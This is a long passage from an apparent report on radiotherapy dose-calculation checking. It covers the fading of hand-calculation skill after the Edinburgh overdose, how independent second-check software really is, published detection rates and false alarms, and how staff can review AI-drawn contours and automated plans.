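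Nobody knows how often staff made mistakes when calculating doses by hand. Whenever the second radiographer's answer differed from the first's, at least one of them was wrong, and a rise in these disagreements over the years would have been an early sign of fading skill. The disagreements can't be counted now because staff did the second calculation on loose paper and threw it away.

### How much practice keeps a skill alive?

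The Scottish Government's report recommends that hospitals consider a separate requirement for tasks that staff are authorized to do but rarely perform. For example, staff might need a record of at least three calculations of the relevant type in the past year, for real patients or as exercises. Radiographer A had been averaging a little over one such calculation a year.

Edinburgh's figures show why this target is hard to meet with real patients. The 53 opposed-beam plans needed 106 calculations, or about 26 a year, enough for eight people to do three each. If Radiographer A's five in four years were typical, about 20 people were sharing the work. Restricting the work to eight people would have met the target without any exercises. But some patients need urgent treatment outside normal hours, when a department has to use whoever is there. Planning for this patient had started during a weekend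 on-call period. After the accident, Edinburgh strengthened its on-call staffing and added another calculation check for patients who start treatment at such times.

The number three was an illustration, and research on skill decay does not provide a better one. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled the results of dozens of experiments in which people learned a task and then stopped practicing. After more than a year without practice, performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations, which puts the average person below about 92 percent of people fresh from training. Performance dropped more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks judged on accuracy than on those judged on speed. Calculating a dose is a mental task that depends on accuracy, so there is good reason to expect the skill to fade. The size of the drop does not apply directly to planners, because the pooled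 experiments covered very different tasks and a planner can look up the formula.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. When a machine takes over the normal work, people still have to watch it and step in when it fails. They then need more skill than before, because the situation is unusual, but they have had less practice. Bainbridge suspected that early automated plants relied on operators who had once done the work by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. People get fewer chances to practice as machines become more reliable, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

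Radiotherapy partly fits this account. The first users of planning computers had learned on charts and tables, as the technologists at North Staffordshire had, and most of their successors have not. But Bainbridge was thinking of operators who must take control of a running process within minutes, with no time to look anything up, while a planner normally has tables, a written procedure and a colleague nearby. Forgetting a step is dangerous mainly when the planner feels no need to check, and the two Edinburgh radiographers were confident. Doing three calculations a year might have refreshed their memory, but it could also have made them more certain that they didn't need the procedure.

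### What slips look like in routine work

The University of Utah discovered mistakes in its hand calculations by accident. Its staff still used tables for total body irradiation, in which the whole patient is exposed, and were about to replace them with a form that calculates monitor units automatically. When they tested the form on old cases, they found errors that nobody had noticed at the time. To count the errors, Nelson, Paxton and colleagues (2020), in *FMEA occurrence values for four failure modes occurring using look‐up tables*, redid the dosimetrists' original calculations and the physicists' second checks for five years of cases, 62 patients in all.

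| Type of discrepancy | Share of calculations |
|---|---|
| Rounding a value, or not interpolating between two table entries | 53.1% |
| Typing error | 10.4% |
| Wrong value taken from the table | 6.3% |
| Step skipped or wrongly copied | 4.2% |

(These percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 96 calculations, although the paper gives the total as 109.)

All of the discrepancies changed the monitor units by less than 1.7 percent. The rounding was probably deliberate in most cases, since it saved time and made little difference. One physicist accounted for 38 percent of the instances of rounding among the checkers. The other discrepancies were real mistakes, and the physicists checking the calculations made them about as often as the dosimetrists did.

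This is less reassuring about skill than it first appears, because the records could not have contained a serious error. If a physicist's check revealed a large difference, staff corrected the calculation and kept only the corrected version. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower bound. The results show that people using tables frequently make small slips, but not how often they made big ones that a colleague caught.

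Nelson and colleagues did not think that lack of practice had affected their results, because the clinic did these calculations regularly. Its 62 patients in five years amount to about one a month. Edinburgh made opposed-beam plans at about the same rate, 53 in four years, which the Scottish inspector called infrequent. The descriptions may differ because of how many people shared the work, or because Utah's staff also did hand calculations for electron treatments of the skin. There may also be no clear standard for what counts as regular.

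The Utah count cannot show a decline either, because it covers one period at one clinic, but the same method could. A hospital that has kept treatment sheets from the 1970s or 1980s could recalculate them, sort the errors into the same categories, and compare the rates with recent ones. It would need sheets for similar treatments, with the first attempt still legible. A more direct test would give the same ten written cases to staff who trained before and after planning computers were introduced, though the first group is retiring and few of them have calculated by hand lately.

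Asking staff about their own ability is easier but less informative. *Factors Influencing Radiation Therapists' Perceptions of Performing Manual Monitor Unit Calculations*, by Lam, Tan and colleagues, examines how therapists view hand calculation in a computerized workplace. These perceptions may affect whether people volunteer to practice or insist on a check, but they are a poor guide to accuracy, as Edinburgh's two confident radiographers showed.

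### What new staff must learn

Hand calculation is still part of training, at least in Britain. The National School of Healthcare Science, which sets the curriculum for trainee scientists in the National Health Service, requires those in radiotherapy to calculate plans by hand for static fields (beams that keep one position and shape while they are on) and compare the results with the planning system's. Trainees must show that they have done this "repeatedly, consistently, and effectively over time". Another requirement covers the traditional corrections for field size, wedges and a change of distance, and under a third, trainees must carry out independent monitor-unit calculations and appraise the results critically.

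The requirements for existing staff are looser. Skills for Health's *Check parameters for individual patient treatment for basic calculations and standard plans* is a British occupational standard from 2010 that was due for review in 2012 and is still listed as "current". It requires the checker to recalculate the dose with "alternative data and systems" and to investigate any difference outside the agreed limits. A checker can meet this standard by running a second program, without using tables to calculate the dose by hand.

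Training at the start of a career is also weak evidence of ability later on. Radiographer A had completed the training that the hospital considered adequate for hand calculation. The department had no separate authorization for using RadCalc, and its planning section had told staff that they need not keep evidence of their training. The Scottish Government's inspector concluded that weaknesses in training had probably contributed significantly to the accident. Similar weaknesses have been found outside Edinburgh. *Learning from the Clinical Site Visit*, a review of ten years of visits to British radiotherapy departments, counts 20 reports that raised the training and authorization of staff, although that category covers much more than calculation.

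Pilots and surgeons practise rare tasks on simulators, but practising a dose calculation takes only a sheet of paper and an invented patient. Staff can therefore keep up the skill in a few hours a year. Deciding which skill to keep up is harder for a department, since fluency with the formula did not help anyone in Edinburgh once the two answers disagreed.

### Knowing why two answers differ

When a hand calculation differs slightly from the planning system's result, someone has to decide whether the difference matters. *Comparison of monitor unit calculations performed with a 3D computerized planning system*, a study of three years of such checks, warns that the significance of a difference "may be difficult to determine".

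Leszczynski and Dunscombe (2001), in *Response to "Comment on 'Independent corroboration of monitor unit calculations'"*, distinguish a method's accuracy (how close it comes to the truth) from its precision (how consistent it is). They argue that a hand method less accurate than the computer still works as a check if it is precise and staff understand its systematic errors. Suppose a department's hand calculations for breast treatments always come out 3 percent below the computer's because they treat the curved breast as a flat slab. A plan with that 3 percent difference is then probably fine, and one with perfect agreement should be checked again. Someone who knows only that the department accepts differences of up to, say, 5 percent would pass both.

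The Edinburgh radiographers could operate RadCalc but, in the inspector's judgment, did not understand what its figures meant. Radiographer A said "you have to make the RadCalc fit the calculation". Lifeline Software, which makes RadCalc, told the inspector that the program was well suited to these treatments and that a simpler procedure would have avoided most of the manual steps. The company has an interest in saying so, but the inspector's reconstruction supports it. With the correct inputs, RadCalc's figure was within about 1 percent of the right setting.

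Staff had reason to suspect the software first. Two people had agreed on the hand calculation, and RadCalc had a reputation in the department for going wrong on this type of plan. Suppose that two radiographers make the same mistake in one plan out of 100, and that staff set up RadCalc wrongly in one out of five. In 1,000 plans, the hand calculation alone would be wrong in 8 and RadCalc alone would be wrong in 198. Anyone who blamed the software for a disagreement would be right 96 percent of the time. But in the other 4 percent of disagreements, a patient would get the wrong dose, and repeating the hand calculation takes a few minutes. The Scottish Government's report now recommends that staff also go back to the source data and the hand calculation if the cause of a disagreement is not immediately evident.

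The size of the gap was also a clue. A planner who forgets that there are two beams is wrong by a factor of two, while a badly set up program can be wrong by almost any amount. A person who understood both calculations would have seen that 493 is about twice 244 and thought of the beams at once.

It is doubtful that staff had lost this understanding, since nothing suggests they ever had it. RadCalc was newer than the tables, the department had changed the instructions seven months before the accident, and nobody had taught the radiographers how the program calculated its answer. The physicist accepted the altered figures despite having considerable experience with RadCalc. The trainee curriculum at least addresses the gap. The National School of Healthcare Science suggests that trainees consider beforehand what they will do if their own calculation differs significantly from the planning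 system's, and whom they will ask if they cannot resolve the difference.

The inspector also wanted departments to record some of what experienced radiographers know about normal settings. In both Glasgow and Edinburgh, the monitor units were far above the normal figure for the treatment. The report recommends that departments store the expected range for common treatments and compare each new setting with it, by eye or electronically, before the first session. Staff who have never calculated such a treatment could also use these ranges, although they would be least reliable for rare treatments, because a department has few past cases on which to base them.

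Working backward from the answer would have caught the error in this patient's calculation. *Towards Safer Radiotherapy* gives this reverse checking as an example of a genuinely different method. The checker starts with the 493 MU on the sheet and multiplies by the output of 0.983 cGy per monitor unit, then by 0.826 for the depth. This gives 400 cGy at the vertebra from one side of the neck. With the same dose from the other side, the patient would receive 800 cGy a day, twice the prescribed 400 cGy.

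## What replaced the hand calculation, and how independent is it?

Working backward from the monitor units by hand takes a few minutes for two plain beams like those in Edinburgh. But a large share of patients now have intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), and nobody can do this calculation by hand for an IMRT plan in a reasonable time. Most departments that still do a second calculation for these plans use a second computer program.

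### Why the old method stopped working

In IMRT, the treatment machine shapes its beam with two banks of thin metal leaves that slide in and out. The leaves form many small openings one after another, and the machine delivers a share of the monitor units through each one. For a plan with seven beam directions and 15 openings per direction, a checker would need 105 separate calculations, which would take almost nine hours at five minutes each. In volumetric-modulated arc therapy (VMAT), a form of IMRT, the leaves move while the machine rotates around the patient, so the beam's shape changes continually.

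Calculating the dose at one well-chosen point doesn't solve the problem. *Commissioning results of an automated treatment planning verification system* calls a second hand calculation impractical for IMRT, and warns that even software checks of a single point fail when the point lies behind a closed leaf. The dose there comes from leakage and scattered radiation, which the simple formula describes poorly. Even when the result at one point is correct, there can be large errors elsewhere in the beam. For that reason, *Secondary Calculations*, a paper from Sun Nuclear, which sells checking software, calls it flawed to apply the logic of hand calculation to these beams.

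Experience with normal machine settings also helps less. Tsai, Engler and Liu (2002), in *Quasi‐independent monitor unit calculation for intensity modulated sequential tomotherapy*, describe an early form of IMRT that needed far more monitor units than conventional treatment, and call the relation between monitor units and dose "obscure". Their method for checking each beam's setting agreed with the plan to within 5 percent for all 41 beams tested, from 14 patients. That would expose a gross error, but hand calculations for simple beams usually differ from the plan by only 1 to 3 percent.

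Better modeling of the body caused a separate problem, even for simple beams. Suppose a tumor lies 10 cm deep, behind 5 cm of soft tissue and 5 cm of lung. Lung is about a fifth as dense as water, so the beam weakens as if it crossed only 6 cm of water. Edinburgh's tables give 64.8 percent of the dose at 10 cm and about 80 percent at 6 cm, or 75 percent after allowing for the tumor's greater distance from the source. A checker who treated the lung as water would set about 15 percent more monitor units than a correct plan.

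A careful checker can look up the dose at 6 cm instead, but this correction has limits. In *Dosimetric inter-institutional comparison in European radiotherapy centres*, Gershkevitsh, Pesznyak and colleagues report an audit of planning systems at 60 centers in eight countries between 2007 and 2012. Auditors compared the calculated dose with measurements inside a model of a human chest. Some older planning programs corrected for lung mainly by adjusting the depth, as the checker does, and ignored how particles travel sideways. Some of their results in lung material were wrong by up to 17 percent. Newer programs are more accurate, so a correct modern plan can differ substantially from a simple check done without mistakes.

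### What the American guidance asks for

The American Association of Physicists in Medicine has issued separate reports on checking simpler plans and IMRT plans. In the report on simpler plans, Stern and colleagues in the association's Task Group 114 reconsidered the purpose of a second calculation now that the planning system usually models the patient in more detail than the check does. Exact agreement is no longer a realistic goal, so the check is mainly useful for catching errors too large to be explained by the known differences between the methods.

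The usual method for simple beams is still close to a hand calculation. *Modulation factors calculated with an EPID‐derived MLC fluence model* summarizes the Task Group 114 approach, in which a physicist calculates the dose in a simple block of tissue from standard factors, then corrects for features of the patient such as lung. This check should use its own program or tables and its own beam data files.

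Task Group 114 offers action levels, which are differences large enough that staff should look for the cause. These are guidelines, not requirements, and range from 2 percent, when the methods are similar and the geometry is simple, to 5 percent for small beams or lung when the methods differ. When a difference exceeds the action level, staff need to recheck the inputs, especially the depth and tissue densities, and whether the chosen point is in an unsuitable place. If that doesn't explain the difference, they have to measure the dose.

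Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues (2021) call independent verification a mainstay of quality assurance in *Report of AAPM Task Group 219 on independent calculation-based dose/MU verification*, which covers IMRT. They also advise on how to choose, commission and regularly test the programs that do it. The task group suggests a limit of 3 percent for the combined dose from all beams in uniform tissue and up to 5 percent where densities vary, according to Chatchumnan, Vimolnoch and colleagues (2025) in *Towards implementation of independent calculation-based dose verification in proton therapy*.

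Clinics had established their own practices well before this guidance. In a 2012 survey of the association's members, Zhu and colleagues found that about 31 percent of respondents did not use checking software for VMAT. More than half of the software's users calculated the dose at a single point, and only 6 percent calculated it throughout the body. The most common answer about the acceptable difference for VMAT, given by 34 percent, was that they specified no limit. Without a limit, someone has to judge each difference, which requires more understanding of both programs than comparing a number with a threshold. Three-dimensional checks have become more common since the survey.

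The task group's report gives advice on commercial products, but its original disclosure statement omitted that two authors came from commercial companies. *Erratum to report of AAPM Task Group 219* added this information. The other authors outnumber these two, and the central advice to check doses with a separate program predates the companies' products.

### How the second program works

The check begins with an export from the planning system. At the Bangkok hospital where Chatchumnan and colleagues work, this includes the patient's CT scan, the plan, the outlines of the tumor and organs, and the calculated dose. The second program converts the brightness of each part of the scan into a tissue density. It then uses a mathematical model of the treatment machine to simulate the beams and recalculate the dose throughout the patient. Finally, it compares its dose with the planning system's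 and reports whether the differences are within the department's limits.

| Input | Usual origin | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CT scan | Planning system | Both programs use the wrong anatomy |
| Outlines of tumor and organs | Planning system | Both report doses for the wrong region |
| Beam directions, leaf positions, monitor units | Planning system | The check shows an error only if they don't produce the planned dose |
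| Conversion of the scan to densities | Second program | The doses may disagree |
| Model of the machine | Supplier's data or the department's measurements | The doses disagree unless both models contain the same error |
| Method of calculation | Second program | The doses may disagree |

The check therefore tests whether the plan's settings would deliver the plan's dose. If an oncologist outlines the wrong lymph node, or a planner types 3 Gy where the prescription was 2 Gy, the two programs can still calculate the same dose. Someone has to compare the plan with the original prescription to find the typing error.

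A program that checks the exported plan also misses errors that arise later. Sun Nuclear's *Patient Specific QA* (2021) states that a second calculation can never detect errors in transferring data to the machine, delivering the beam or positioning the patient. At North Staffordshire, the technologists reduced a setting that the planning system had calculated correctly, so a program that read the exported plan would have found no error. It could have caught the mistake only if staff had entered the final setting from the treatment sheet.

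Programs usually compare the two doses with a measure called gamma, which allows for small shifts in position as well as differences in dose. With limits of 3 percent and 3 mm, the program looks around each point for the location that gives the smallest value of:

√((dose difference ÷ 3%)² + (distance ÷ 3 mm)²)

The point passes if this value is 1 or less. A match that differs by 2 percent and lies 2 mm away gives 0.94, so the point passes. The gamma pass rate is the percentage of points that pass.

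Published accounts differ on the threshold Task Group 219 recommends. Chatchumnan and colleagues cite an action limit of 88 to 90 percent of points, using 3 percent and 2 mm, while Hoffmann, Linaa and Møller (2025), in *Independent secondary dose calculation for patient‐specific quality assurance*, cite a pass rate above 95 percent with the same settings. These may be two different thresholds, since departments often set a stricter limit for flagging unusual results and a looser one for requiring action.

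A high pass rate can also hide a uniform error. If a plan delivers 2.5 percent too little dose everywhere, every point passes a 3 percent test. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore also compared the average dose to the tumor.

### False alarms set the limits

Hoffmann and colleagues ran two second-check programs, SciMoCa and Mobius3D, on the plans of 100 consecutive patients at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark, five from each of 20 types of treatment. SciMoCa uses Monte Carlo simulation, which follows the random paths of many particles. Mobius3D uses a faster method that approximates how radiation spreads. They tried SciMoCa both with the supplier's standard models of the treatment machines and with models based on Aarhus's own measurements.

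They counted a plan as failing if it missed the limits for both the gamma pass rate and the average tumor dose.

| Limits: gamma setting and pass rate; tumor dose | Mobius3D | SciMoCa, standard model | SciMoCa, local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 3 mm, 90%; within 4.5% | 3% fail | not given | not given |
| 2% and 2 mm, 95%; within 1.5% | 56% fail | 1% fail | 2% fail |
| 2% and 1 mm, 95%; within 1% | not given | 8% fail | 4% fail |

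All the IMRT and VMAT plans had passed the hospital's measurements, so most of the 56 failures were presumably false alarms. A department that used Mobius3D with those limits would have to investigate more than half its plans. Hoffmann and colleagues write that the rate of false alarms usually determines the limits. The 4.5 percent limit for Mobius3D in the table therefore reflects how many false alarms the Aarhus staff could handle with that program, and is little guide to how large an error would harm a patient.

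Failing a plan only when it misses both limits reduces false alarms further, but it also lets some errors through. With the middle row's settings, a plan with a uniform error of 1.8 percent misses the limit for tumor dose but passes the gamma test at every point, so it does not count as a failure. An error of that size is probably acceptable for one patient. It matters more if the cause is a wrong value in the planning system, because then every patient on that machine gets the same error.

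The more accurate program let the hospital use much tighter limits with fewer false alarms. Hand calculations were cruder than the plan but still useful, because large errors stood out. To find errors of 1 or 2 percent, the checking program has to be about as accurate as the planning program, which makes it about as complicated.

### When both checks depend on the same thing

Suppose one check misses one error in ten. If a second check also misses one in ten, and its failures are unrelated to those of the first, only one error in 100 gets past both. But if the second check misses half of the errors that the first one missed, one in 20 gets through, which is five times as many. The general rule is:

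chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

In the independent case this is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. In the other case it is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05.

A small overlap between the checks is enough to produce the worse result. Suppose 47 of 1,000 errors come from something that all the checks depend on, such as a wrong measurement of the beam, so no check can find them. If each check also misses 53 of the other 953, it misses 100 in total, or one in ten, as before. A second check finds all but about three of the 53 that the first missed, leaving about 50 errors.

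| Number of checks | Errors left if the checks are independent | Errors left if 47 are common to all checks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 10 | 50 |
| Three | 1 | 47 |

With shared data, the third check finds only three more errors. Even a perfect second program would miss the same 47. A different kind of check, such as a measurement by an outside auditor, could catch many of those, though it might miss more errors overall. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often a planning system and its second check fail together. Still, the table shows why adding another similar program may be a poor use of money.

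*Commissioning of the Mobius3D independent dose verification system for TomoTherapy* points out that the planning system and the program that checks it usually need the same measurements of the department's beams, so an error in those measurements can affect both. It concludes that such a check is not completely independent. At Aarhus, the measurements used for SciMoCa's local models were largely the same as those used for the planning system. The hospital also set the leaf positions in both SciMoCa models from tests it had used to commission the planning system.

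Standard data from the supplier avoid local mistakes and would probably have exposed the wrong beam data in the IAEA's Event 24, but they may not fit the local machine. In Aarhus, SciMoCa's standard model gave a lower tumor dose than the plan for all five lung patients treated with one type of beam. The difference disappeared with the local model. Hoffmann and colleagues advise testing standard models thoroughly before use, which again means comparing them with local measurements. A department can limit the overlap by having a second physicist repeat a few key measurements with different equipment.

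The check can also lose independence when physicists adjust the second program. Bismack, Dolan and colleagues (2022), in *Model refinement increases confidence levels and clinical agreement*, describe how physicists at a Detroit hospital system tested models of nine treatment machines and changed the leaf settings where they thought it necessary. They compared the results with measurements on film and with the planning system. Fitting a model to film makes it more accurate, but fitting it to the planning system builds that system's errors into the check. Agreement improves in both cases, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that the check works.

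*A hybrid method to improve efficiency of patient specific SRS and SBRT* describes a similar process. A department and its supplier made a separate model in the checking software for each of the planning system's two calculation methods. The machine delivers the same dose whichever method the planner chooses, so having two models suggests that the staff fitted the check at least partly to the planning system, although they also tested it against measurements.

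Errors in beam data matter because they appear to be common. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a recent report by the association's Task Group 360, which found that faults such as wrong output factors and poor modeling of the leaves are the main sources of error that checks of individual plans need to catch. An audit service in Houston found that most errors in delivering IMRT involved the planning system's dose calculation, according to *Monitor unit verification for Varian TrueBeam VMAT plans using Monte Carlo calculations*.

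The European audit gives a rough idea of how much a second calculation could find. Auditors collected 190 sets of data, one for each combination of beam and calculation method, and found discrepancies in about 10 percent. Half of the discrepancies came from the planning system's data and beam models, 39 percent from beam calibration and 11 percent from mechanical faults. A second program that used the center's own calibration could have found only the half that came from the planning system, and only where its own data did not contain the same mistake.

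A physicist can find some of those errors with a printed table and no sophisticated software. Gershkevitsh and colleagues report that auditors found typing mistakes in the beam data by comparing output and wedge factors with published values for the same kind of machine and investigating differences of more than 4 percent.

### How many errors do the checks catch?

To measure a check's detection rate, researchers need plans they know to be wrong, which auditors can provide. In 2019, Stephen Kry and colleagues at the Houston audit service used more than 300 tests in which hospitals planned and delivered IMRT to a plastic model of a head and neck. Detectors inside the model recorded the dose, so the auditors knew which treatments were unacceptable. Recalculating the plan with a separate program was about 12 times as sensitive at detecting these failures as the hospitals' own measurements before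 treatment.

This is good evidence for software checks, but the auditors used Mobius3D with their own reference models of the machines, so the recalculation did not depend on the hospital's beam data. A hospital that loads its own measurements into the same program should expect to catch fewer errors.

The result also reflects how poorly the hospitals' measurements performed. Before treatment, staff commonly deliver an IMRT plan to a detector or a plastic block and compare the measured dose with the predicted dose. Zhu and colleagues cite studies in which such measurements detected only 5 percent of faulty plans.

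One reason is that a uniform block does not resemble a patient. In Bangkok, Chatchumnan and colleagues compared measurements in a block with a Monte Carlo recalculation for 50 proton therapy plans, which use protons instead of X-rays. On average, 99.2 percent of points passed the measurement test. Only 95.9 percent passed the recalculation, which used the patient's own scan, even though its distance limit was more lenient. Agreement was worst in the chest, where tissue densities vary most. None of these plans was known to be wrong, so these percentages are not detection rates, but the measurement apparently did not test the part of the calculation that was hardest to get right. The hospital still advises against replacing measurement with recalculation.

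Physicists disagree about what this evidence means for daily practice. At a joint American and Canadian meeting in 2020, Kry argued that checks of individual plans should move to calculation, and Andrea McNiven argued that current methods would remain essential. Sun Nuclear's *Addressing Misconceptions on IMRT Quality Assurance* (2021) accepts many of Kry's points but defends using measurement to confirm that the machine can deliver the plan. Sun Nuclear has a commercial interest in the debate, but its point about delivery is correct, since a calculation cannot reveal a leaf that sticks. Measuring the dose in or behind the patient can reveal errors in both calculation and delivery, but only once treatment has begun.

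Researchers can also plant errors in plans and count how many a check finds. Hoffmann and colleagues object that such tests are always somewhat arbitrary, because the researcher decides what counts as an error. For example, a program with a 5 percent limit would probably find every planted error of 20 percent and none of 3 percent, so its detection rate would depend on which size the researcher chose. Planted errors also cover only the kinds of mistake that someone has thought of, and the double loops in Panama would probably not have been among them.

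In 2012, Eric Ford and colleagues studied real errors by reviewing 4,407 incidents that staff had reported at two American clinics. None of the incidents had harmed a patient. For the 292 that could have been severe, they judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each one. A physicist's review of the whole plan before treatment could have caught 63 percent. Every other check could have caught less than 50 percent, and measuring IMRT plans before treatment added little. Seven checks together could have caught 97 percent, and adding more did not improve on that. The table above shows the same pattern, with no check detecting the last few errors.

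The 63 percent is an upper limit because it counts what a careful review could have found. Staff often miss things they could have found, as they did with Lisa Norris's form in Glasgow. The records also contain only errors that somebody eventually noticed. An error that affects both the planning system and its second check may never be reported, so this kind of study undercounts the errors for which independence matters most.

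### Where British staff find errors

The UK Health Security Agency's *Biennial radiotherapy error data analysis and learning report* lists how staff detected the error for 19,694 of the error reports from 2022 and 2023. The most common method, reviewing the images radiographers take of the patient in the treatment room, accounted for 2,880 reports, or 14.6 percent. Staff can use these images to check the patient's position but not the dose.

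Final checks at the treatment machine appear to be finding a smaller share of errors, down from 19.7 percent of detections in 2019 to 7.7 percent in 2023. Part of the fall may reflect changes in record-keeping. In 2022 and 2023, 89 percent of reports recorded how the error was found, up from about half in the previous two-year period. The increase came largely from the agency's staff, who worked out the method from the descriptions in 8,159 reports and may classify the same event differently than hospitals do.

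The agency also counts the checks that should have stopped an error but did not. Of the 13,715 failures it identified, 4,128 (30 percent) were in checks at the end of a stage of the work, such as planning or treatment. Every patient goes through several of these checks, so they have many chances to fail, and the agency has no count of the times they worked. The 30 percent figure therefore does not show that they are less reliable than other checks.

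We can learn little about second calculations from these figures. The largest category of error, with 2,875 reports, involved producing images in the treatment room, often because equipment had failed, and no dose calculation could have prevented those errors. To judge the second calculation, hospitals would have to record how many plans it tested, how many it flagged, and how many of the flagged plans were wrong. The software already produces the first two numbers, so staff would only need to record why each flagged plan failed the check.

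### Does anyone understand the result?

For IMRT, the case for software is strong. A program can recalculate the dose throughout the patient, not just at one point. It does the same arithmetic every time, whereas the physicists at the University of Utah made small slips in their hand checks about as often as the dosimetrists they were checking. It also needs no time on the treatment machine. Removing the software would leave most IMRT plans with no second calculation.

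Critics can reply that the person doing a hand calculation had a reason to ask whether the depth, the distance and the wedge made sense, because they had to write each one down. Someone who runs a second program may see only that the plan passed. At Edinburgh, staff overrode a correct warning from such a program because they did not understand its figures.

The Aarhus results show how much expertise it can take to explain a disagreement between two programs. Hoffmann and colleagues traced some failures to the way the programs treated the edge of the body, where a small cube of the scan is partly skin and partly air. Another failure came from the foam inside a support under a breast patient. Neither problem affected the tumor dose. Physicists who had set up both programs could work this out, but a planner who saw only the pass rate could not, and might reasonably have suspected an error in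 the tumor dose. In departments like this one, that understanding survives mainly among the few people who commission the software.

No one knows how much this reduces safety. None of the detection studies measured whether staff could explain the results, and a person who understands a calculation can still make the same mistake as a colleague, as both radiographers did in Edinburgh. The objection is strongest for simple treatments, where a hand calculation takes a few minutes and the department can choose to do one.

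Hand calculation also has a limited use in departments that treat mainly with IMRT. A planning system generally uses the same calibration and much of the same beam data for plain beams as for modulated ones. A physicist can plan one plain beam on a block of water, calculate its monitor units by hand from the original measurements, and compare the result with the system's. Repeating this after every software or data change would expose a wrong output factor before it reached any patient's plan. It would not test how the system models the leaves, which requires a measurement.

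## What can staff still check when AI contours and plans the treatment?

A second dose program uses the outlines of the tumor and organs without checking them, and in many hospitals AI now draws these outlines, a task called contouring. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, a 2026 interview study of English radiotherapy staff, reports that contouring requires marking the edge of each healthy organ near the beams on up to a hundred slices of a CT scan. An oncologist usually outlines the target, the region that should get the full dose. The planning system then concentrates dose inside the target's outline and limits it inside the organs' outlines, so an error in an outline affects the whole plan.

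AI outlining programs learn from scans that people have already outlined. In the usual method, described in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), each small cube of a training scan has a label, such as bladder or rectum, and a neural network learns patterns that let it label the cubes of a new scan.

AI can also help with the plan itself. *The use of artificial intelligence in stereotactic ablative body radiotherapy* describes programs that draw on past treatments to propose beam angles and dose distributions. Some systems do both the contouring and the planning. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype of one such system, the Radiation Planning Assistant, which the MD Anderson Cancer Center is developing for clinics in poorer countries. A user uploads a scan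 and enters the prescription, the targets and the safety margins. The software then does all the contouring and produces a finished plan.

Outlining is by far the most common use of AI in radiotherapy. Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, surveyed 80 American radiotherapy professionals in the second half of 2025. Of the 68 who used AI, 60 used it for outlining and 16 for treatment planning. The respondents volunteered through a mailing list and a conference, so the share using AI, 85 percent, is probably too high for the whole profession, but the gap between outlining and planning is wide enough to be credible. Vorbach, Putz and colleagues (2025), in *Contouring in transition*, found that 107 of 163 respondents in German-speaking countries routinely used AI outlining in 2024. At the University of Pennsylvania, which introduced a commercial program in 2022, use has reached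 95 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*. Fully automatic planning is at an earlier stage, though Court and colleagues expect it to become common within a few years.

Software also checks finished plans. Semeniuk and Wroe (2026), in *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool*, argue that such programs can verify many settings in seconds and free physicists to check the items that are hard to automate. Comparing a plan with a list of rules doesn't require AI, and figures on how many departments use AI to check plans are hard to find.

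### What would an independent check compare?

Staff can check the dose in an AI plan as they would in any other plan, with a second program or a measurement, because the same physics determines the dose.

No formula gives the correct outline. Most organs at least have a visible edge and a written definition, but the target is harder to outline because it usually includes tissue around the tumor where cancer cells may have spread without showing on any scan. In *Enhancing the precision and uniformity of clinical target volume delineation*, Chinese oncologists averaging more than a decade of experience outlined the target for the same patients with cervical cancer. In one case, the largest volume was 1.86 times the smallest. If an AI outline differs from an oncologist's by that much, staff can't tell from the difference alone which one is wrong.

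| Part of the plan | What staff can compare it with |
|---|---|
| Organ outline | The scan, a written definition, another person's outline |
| Target outline | The scan, the medical record, another oncologist's judgment |
| Safety margin | The prescribed margin, which a computer can redraw |
| Choice of beams and dose distribution | The hospital's dose limits, or a rival plan |
| Monitor units | A second calculation or a measurement |

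The closest thing to an independent check of an outline would be a second oncologist drawing the target without seeing the first version. That would use up the time AI is supposed to save, so in practice a reviewer opens the AI outline and corrects it. By contrast, the second radiographer at Edinburgh started with a blank sheet. The Royal College of Radiologists warns of anchoring bias, the undue influence of the first version a person sees. It also notes that AI outlines tend to have smooth edges and plausible shapes, which makes some errors hard to spot.

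### A correct dose in the wrong place

The isocentric beam from earlier sections gives 4 Gy a day to a tumor 10 cm deep with about 470 MU. Suppose the target is 8 cm long from top to bottom and AI leaves out the top 2 cm. The planner adds a 1 cm margin at each end of the 6 cm outline and so uses a beam 8 cm long. The beam starts 1 cm below the bottom of the target and stops 1 cm short of the top.

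By convention, the edge of a beam is where the dose has dropped to half, and the dose falls steeply beyond it. The top centimeter of the target therefore gets less than half the prescribed dose, and cancer there may survive.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Hand calculation for the middle of the outline | About 470 MU, as planned |
| Second program, whole body | Same dose as the plan |
| Measurement of the beam | Same dose as the plan |
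| Planning system's report on the target | Full dose throughout the outline |
| Comparing the outline with the scan | Top 2 cm missing |

Only the last check can find the error, and it depends on someone recognizing the top of the target on the scan.

Court and colleagues produced a milder version of this in real plans. They deliberately entered a 3 mm safety margin around the prostate instead of the hospital's standard 4 mm behind it and 6 mm in every other direction. The margin allows for movement and imperfect positioning. The hospital also required 98 percent of the enlarged target to receive at least 57 Gy of the prescribed 60. The plans met this requirement when checked against the target with the wrong margin, with a median of 59.0 Gy, but failed when checked against the correct target, with a median of 56.2 Gy. Here a person entered the wrong margin, but the effect on the dose was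 the same as if AI had drawn the target too small.

### Five physicists and twenty automatic plans

Court and colleagues then tested whether a physicist's normal review would catch such mistakes. They generated automatic plans for 20 patients with prostate cancer and planted errors in five. Four plans had the 3 mm margin, and some had a prescription of 66 Gy instead of 60. Five physicists reviewed the plans separately, with the hospital's written rules but without the form containing the wrong values.

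The physicists found 80 percent of the wrong prescriptions, by the paper's count, and never questioned a correct one. (The paper's list of cases shows only two wrong prescriptions, which four and three of the five physicists found. That would be 70 percent.)

Their results on margins were much worse. Two physicists did not check margins and missed all four errors. The other three found every error but also objected to most of the correct plans.

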